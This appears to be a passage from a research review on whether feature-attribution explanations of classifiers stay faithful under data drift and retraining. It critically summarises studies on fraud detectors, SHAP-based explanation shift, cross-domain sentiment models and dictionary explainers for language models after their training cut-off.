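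The limits varied widely. On short Yelp reviews, the average upper limit was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. Normalising often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed the order of the attribution methods within a model. Kendall's rank correlation between the orders before and after normalising was at least 0.81 for methods, but as low as 0.25 for models.

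Edin and colleagues list eleven studies whose comparisons between models may mislead, including Chrysostomou and Aletras's study of other domains. That study's main comparisons, like those of Zhao and colleagues, use the same model on different texts, so the criticism does not apply to them in that form. But the limits on the score also vary from text to text within one model. The ranking of methods within each period is therefore probably reliable, including scaled attention's first place on most datasets. The change in a method's score from one period to the next is less reliable, because the best possible score may have changed too.

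Odd fragments are also a problem for normalised AOPC. Its limits come from a search for the orders with the most extreme effects, and Hase and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers give extreme responses to some fragments. If later fragments produce even more extreme responses, the limits will move further apart and an equally good explanation may get a lower normalised score. Using the normalisation with a classifier trained on fragments would reduce this risk, at least for the gaps.

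Hase and colleagues, Zhao and Aletras, and Edin and colleagues tested their repairs on standard datasets without splitting the data by date. Edin and colleagues came closest to a later-period test by also running models on reviews from a different source than the training data. None of these results establish how soft deletion or normalised AOPC would behave on later text. Plain deletion also remains in use, for example in Firmawan and Darnoto's July 2026 study, which masked whole tokens. Among the 2022 results, normalised AOPC would be most informative for FactCheck, where it could show whether the best possible scores fell for the later stories.

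## Fixed and retrained models followed through successive periods

The 2022 study tested one frozen model at a time on two later periods. Organisations often keep a model in use for longer and retrain it along the way. Suppose a classifier trained on restaurant reviews up to 2020 labels the reviews of the next three years, and its developers train a replacement each year. They could measure three different things about the models' explanations.

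| Measurement | Model | Explanations | What a fall or change means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of fresh explanations | The 2020 model | Computed anew for each later review | The attribution method describes the same model less accurately |
| Faithfulness of old explanations | The latest replacement | Taken from the 2020 model | The replacement relies on different words |
| Change in the attributions | The 2020 model | Computed anew for each later review | Different words matter now, and the explanations may be as faithful as ever |

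Researchers have made all three measurements, but mostly on data other than text.

### A fraud detector and its explanations

Ozechi made the first two measurements over four successive windows, using 590,540 card transactions rather than text. Every transaction has values for the same 376 features, so nothing in the data corresponds to a new word or to an old word in a new sense. The study can show whether explanations lose faithfulness as inputs change in general, but it does not test attention, gradients or LIME on later text.

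Ozechi sorted the transactions by date, used the earliest 60% as training data, and split the rest into four windows, W1 to W4, of 59,054 transactions each. In each window, between 54% and 70% of the features had a distribution significantly different from that in the training data. However, with so many transactions, even a tiny change is statistically significant, and the average Jensen–Shannon divergence per feature stayed below 0.002.

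Ozechi also looked for a change in P(y | x), the relation between a transaction's features and whether it is fraudulent. A classifier trained on the earliest data did not become significantly worse at recognising fraud. A second classifier, trained to tell old transactions from new ones, did no better when it also received the fraud labels. He concluded that only the inputs had drifted. The second test is weak because only 3% to 4% of the transactions are fraudulent, so the label can add little information about the period of a typical transaction.

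The model he explained is an Isolation Forest, which detects unusual transactions without using the fraud labels. Each tree repeatedly splits the training transactions on a random feature at a random cut-off. An unusual transaction ends up alone after few splits, so it gets a high anomaly score.

To explain a score, Ozechi used ExIFFI, an attribution method designed for such forests. It follows the transaction down each tree and credits the feature used at every split with

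λ = (training transactions that reach the split) / (training transactions that continue on the same branch)

If 100 transactions reach a split on the amount paid and only two of them go the same way as the transaction being explained, the amount gets a credit of 50. A split that divides them evenly gives its feature a credit of 2. ExIFFI adds up the credits over all splits and trees.

His fidelity measure resembles comprehensiveness. It replaces the five highest-scoring features with their median values from the training data, scores the changed transaction x′, and computes

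fidelity = |score(x′) − score(x)| / |score(x) + ε|

where ε is a small constant. If the anomaly score changes from 0.600 to 0.579, fidelity is 3.5%.

Replacing the top feature changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one, and with 20 features the ratio was 12.2. These ratios can't show whether the measure captures relevance to the decision or just the size of the alteration, although Ozechi takes them as evidence of relevance. ExIFFI favours features with unusual values, so replacing them with their medians alters the transaction more than replacing random features, many of which are already close to theirs.

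### Fresh explanations of a fixed detector

Ozechi trained one forest on the earliest 60% of the data and four others on a single window each, then applied all five to every window. The table gives the fidelity of each forest's explanations, as a percentage change in the score. Bold figures mark the window a forest was trained on.

| Training data | W1 | W2 | W3 | W4 | Change from W1 to W4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
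| Earliest 60% | 3.49 | 3.37 | 3.27 | 3.17 | −9.1% |
| W1 | **3.28** | 3.08 | 3.06 | 2.93 | −10.7% |
| W2 | 3.35 | **2.90** | 3.08 | 3.04 | −9.2% |
| W3 | 3.14 | 2.86 | **2.95** | 3.03 | −3.5% |
| W4 | 3.06 | 2.90 | 2.90 | **2.89** | −5.6% |

Fidelity is lower in W4 than in W1 for all five forests. Ozechi attributes this to drift and concludes that a fixed model is not enough to keep explanations faithful.

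The forest trained on W4 has its lowest fidelity on W4, and the forests trained on W2 and W3 have higher fidelity on later windows than on their own. Distance from the training data cannot explain these results. Something about the transactions in W1 seems to give every forest a higher score there. Fidelity declines steadily after the training period only for the forests trained on the earliest 60% and on W1. The study gives no confidence intervals for these small differences.

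Even the steady decline does not necessarily mean that ExIFFI ranked the features less accurately. In the original forest, the top five features' share of total importance fell from 0.18 in W1 to 0.17 in W4, and importance spread over more features. Replacing five features would then change the score less even if the ranking were perfect, just as deleting two words changes a text classifier's output less when five words share the evidence. Comparing the original forest's fidelity with that of random features in each window would help show whether the ranking got worse, but Ozechi reports random scores by window only for the retrained forests.

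Ozechi argues that organisations should monitor fidelity separately because detection metrics do not show when it falls. But he acknowledges that detection and fidelity declined together in his own results, where the original forest's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The FactCheck stories of 2022 are better evidence for separate monitoring, since their faithfulness scores fell sharply while F1 did not.

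The two studies differ in their data, models, attribution methods and scores, and Ozechi's percentages are not ratios to a random baseline. The small decline on card transactions therefore does not make the large fall on FactCheck less credible.

### Old explanations of a retrained detector

For the second measurement, Ozechi took the five features that the original forest's explanation ranked highest and replaced them in the input to a retrained forest. He compared the effect with that of replacing the retrained forest's own top five.

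| Window | Retrained forest's own explanation | Original forest's explanation | Random features | Original / own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.19% | 0.75 |
| W2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.19% | 0.72 |
| W3 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.19% | 0.77 |
| W4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.21% | 0.72 |

The original explanation still identifies features that matter to the retrained forest, with at least 13 times the effect of random ones. It is consistently less faithful than the retrained forest's new explanation, but the difference does not grow from W1 to W4. Ozechi reports a 25% to 30% advantage for the new explanation. His ratios imply that the score change is 30% to 39% larger with the new explanation than with the original, or equivalently, 23% to 28% smaller with the original.

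He recommends computing new explanations after every update if they have to describe current decisions accurately. That is sensible, but his results do not show that drift made the old explanations less faithful. An Isolation Forest chooses its splits at random, so two forests trained on the same transactions would also differ. The study did not measure how much of the gap comes from randomness alone, which it could have done by training a second forest on the original data and testing the old explanations on it.

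Randomness would produce a gap that appears at the first retraining and then stays level. Ozechi describes the retrained forests inconsistently: in his methods section each is trained on one window, but in his results section each is trained on all data up to that window. The forest trained on W4 alone had a fidelity of 2.9% in W4, while the table above gives 4.1%, so the table probably shows the cumulative forests. If their data include the earliest 60%, the W1 forest shares 86% of its training transactions with the original and the W4 forest shares 60%, yet the old explanations fit both about equally well.

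Text classifiers also vary with the random seed, so a developer who tests old word scores on a retrained BERT needs the same control. The size of the gap for BERT is unknown.

### When an explanation becomes obsolete

Haug, Braun and colleagues (2022), in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, give a general reason why old explanations stop fitting an updated model. They consider models that keep learning as data arrive, such as a credit-scoring model that learns from each new batch of customers. Their argument starts from local accuracy, which generalises the completeness property of Integrated Gradients. With attributions φ_j and a baseline φ_0, the output of the model f at time t is

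f_t(x) = φ_0,t + Σ_j φ_j,t

Suppose a complaint classifier scores a review 2.0: a baseline of 0.5, plus 1.0 for "late" and 0.5 for "delivery". After an update, the same review scores 2.6. The three old numbers add up to only 2.0, so at least one of them must be out of date.

Integrated Gradients and DeepLift have this property, as do the two SHAP methods, apart from sampling error. The other four methods in the 2022 study do not guarantee it, so their attributions can stay the same when the output changes.

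Haug and colleagues say that attributions become obsolete when the model is updated or the data drift. In their setting, drift matters mainly because the model learns from the new data. If the weights and the baseline are frozen, the explanation for a given review stays the same, even if customers start using "late" differently. After an update, an explanation of an old decision is still a correct record of that decision, and it misleads only if someone presents it as the reason for the new model's output.

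Recomputing every stored explanation after every update would be expensive, so Haug and colleagues designed a method called CDLEEDS to find the ones that need it:

1. Group each new observation with similar recent ones, using a tree of clusters that drops branches when they stop receiving data.
2. Record the model's output for the observation minus the baseline output. The baseline is the model's output for a running average of the inputs, in which recent observations count more.
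3. In each cluster, compare the mean of the older half of these records with the mean of the newer half, using a t-test.
4. If the means differ significantly, recompute the attributions of the observations in that cluster.

The test in step 3 takes little compute because it doesn't need the individual attributions, only their sum, which equals the output minus the baseline. However, it cannot detect changes that cancel out. If an update lowers the contribution of "late" from 1.0 to 0.4 and raises that of "delivery" from 0.5 to 1.1, the sum is still 1.5. The explanation now ranks the wrong word first, but the change would not trigger a CDLEEDS alert.

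Haug and colleagues tested CDLEEDS by computing SHAP values for 100 observations in each of four tabular datasets, using a logistic regression that kept learning. CDLEEDS needed 56% fewer recalculations than recomputing at every step on electricity prices, 80% fewer on census records, and 96% fewer on both bank marketing data and answers to an IQ test. The stored values differed from the current SHAP values by 0.10 to 0.45 on average. Haug and colleagues consider this difference negligible because some attributions reached 17.5 or −24, but those are extreme values, and an error of 0.45 could matter for a typical attribution.

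CDLEEDS also has to detect drift. On 11 data streams, most with artificial drift, it scored an average of 0.58 out of 1 for finding known drifts without false alarms. The best of six other detectors scored 0.56. None of these experiments measured faithfulness, because they used the current SHAP values as the correct answer.

### Changed attributions can be equally faithful

Developers could also monitor attributions to detect problems. Unlike accuracy, attributions can be computed without correct labels, which may arrive months after the predictions or never. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, defines explanation shift as a statistical difference between the explanations of predictions on training data and those on new data. He proposes it as an indicator of how a shift in the data affects a model, and reports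 that it is more sensitive than methods that compare the distributions directly. The work concerns tabular data.

The paper *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives a mathematical reason for using Shapley values in this way. An input's Shapley values sum to the difference between its prediction and a baseline, the average prediction on the reference data. This property is called local accuracy. If two inputs have different predictions but the same baseline, their Shapley values have different sums, so at least one value must differ. A change in the predictions over time therefore implies a change in the explanations, provided that the reference data stay fixed. If a developer draws new reference data in each period and every prediction rises by 0.1, the average also rises by 0.1 and the Shapley values can stay unchanged.

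The reverse is not true, because explanations can change while predictions do not. In the example from *Explanation Shift*, the model adds two variables, f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the old data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, with all values in each range equally likely. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. If the variables are independent, the predictions have the same distribution in both periods. They run from 1 to 3 and are most often near 2. (The paper gives a uniform distribution from 0 to 3, but this slip does not affect the argument.)

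With the old data as the reference, the Shapley values of this model are x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 1.5. Take the midpoint of each period:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| New data | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | +1 | −1 |

The attributions have clearly changed between the two periods, but a developer who watched only the predictions would notice nothing. The attributions are exact in both periods because the model is linear and the formula gives its true Shapley values. A text classifier could behave similarly if earlier reviewers praised the food and later ones praised the room. Its rationales would shift from "delicious" to "pretty", and both sets could be perfectly faithful.

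The word clouds of the 2022 study fall under this third measurement, so they cannot settle whether the rationales became more or less faithful.

### Attribution drift and falling accuracy

A change in attributions might still predict that a classifier is about to fail. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, tested this on text, though with a change of domain instead of period. They used four collections with positive and negative labels: film reviews, Amazon product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets. They averaged the Integrated Gradients scores of the tokens in each domain to get one vector per domain, and defined attribution drift from a source domain S to a target domain T as

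drift(S, T) = 1 − cos(average attributions in S, average attributions in T)

The drift is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The correlation between drift and the gap in F1 between source and target was computed over the 12 ordered pairs of domains.

| Version of the drift score | Correlation with the gap in F1 |
|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 0.21 |
| The source model applied to both domains | 0.007 |
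| The source model, counting only tokens found in both domains | 0.04 |

None of the three was a useful predictor. Harkare and colleagues explain that drift with the source model was between 0.72 and 0.96 for every pair, which left little variation to correlate with anything. Restricting the comparison to shared tokens left mostly general words such as "great" and "terrible", whose attributions are stable, and removed the domain-specific words that the researchers suspected of causing the failures.

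The version with separate models also gives the same drift in both directions, so it cannot predict when a model will lose more performance in one direction than in the other. In tests of RoBERTa, the model trained on film reviews lost about 10 points of F1 on hotel reviews, while the model trained on hotel reviews lost about 22 points on film reviews.

Twelve pairs are also too few to exclude a moderate relationship. All three results would be compatible with a true correlation of 0.5 even if the pairs were independent, which they are not. The experiment gives good reason not to rely on this drift score as an alarm, but it does not show whether a better score would work. The score might also behave differently over time, because film reviews and tweets share far fewer words than reviews from two different years on the same website.

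Individual attributions may be more useful than their average. In the same study, Harkare and colleagues penalized large attributions during training to keep classifiers from relying heavily on a few domain-specific words. On tweets, the hardest target, the gap in F1 was 0.244 with this training and 0.261 with random tokens in place of the highly attributed ones. This difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, and the other three domains showed no clear difference.

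Harkare and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and even an alarm that predicted every fall in F1 could miss a case like FactCheck.

### Language models after their training cut-off

In these studies, the evidence on word scores for later text comes from BERT. None of them tests word scores for a current large language model, whether fine-tuned as a classifier or prompted to choose a label, on text written after the model's training data end. Such tests may exist.

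The closest evidence from language models concerns a different kind of explanation. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied explanations of a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer. An explainer trained on ordinary text learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them:

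h ≈ W z + b

Here h is the activation, the columns of W are the directions, b is a constant vector, and z contains the strength of each direction, with most entries zero. The explanation lists the active directions, for example one that makes the names of nationalities more likely as the next word. Unlike Integrated Gradients or LIME, this explainer was itself trained on text from a particular period. It can therefore become outdated even when the language model stays fixed and every explanation is newly computed.

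Lim and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, two small and fairly old models, on web text collected after each model's training cut-off. They also used financial filings and prompts designed to induce false statements. For each kind of text, they found the 64 directions that carried most of the model's activation and measured how far these were from the dictionary's 64 main directions. The table converts their published distances into overlap, where 100% is a perfect match. The results in the table are for transcoders, explainers that reconstruct the output of one part of a layer from its input.

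| Text | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Like the explainer's training text | 73% | 53% |
| Later web text | 70% | 41% |
| Financial filings | 25% | 10% |
| Prompts inducing false statements | 22% | 15% |

Time had a much smaller effect than a change in the kind of text. For sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct their input activation, the overlap on later text was unchanged for GPT-2 and fell by about four percentage points for Pythia.

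Lim and colleagues call the distance a "faithfulness gap", but it describes the whole dictionary, not whether a particular explanation is faithful. They also ran deletion tests, removing the 32 most important directions and measuring the effect on the model's output. For the original GPT-2 transcoder, this version of comprehensiveness was 1.02 on later web text and 1.03 on financial filings, although the overlap was 70% on one and 25% on the other. (Values above 1 are possible because removing some directions can have a larger effect than removing all of them.) Overlap therefore poorly predicts how the deletion score differs between kinds of text.

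Updating the explainer helped on later text. Training a new transcoder on that text raised comprehensiveness from 1.02 to 1.12 for GPT-2 and from 1.09 to 1.32 for Pythia. The researchers' method, which adjusts the dictionary to about 2,000 activations from the new text and leaves z unchanged, reached 1.49 for GPT-2 and 1.35 for Pythia. They chose its settings partly by comprehensiveness on other samples of the same kind of text, which may favour it. The main results also omit scores on the original kind of text, so they don't show how much faithfulness had fallen over time before the explainer was updated.

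The same researchers tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, only on the prompts designed to induce false statements. Their results on later text come from models that predict the next word of a web page, and a text classifier may respond differently.

Prompted classifiers would be harder to compare across periods because many organisations use a language model through a provider's service, and the provider may replace the model between periods. Unless the developer can keep using the same version, a test on later text would reflect changes in both the reviews and the model.
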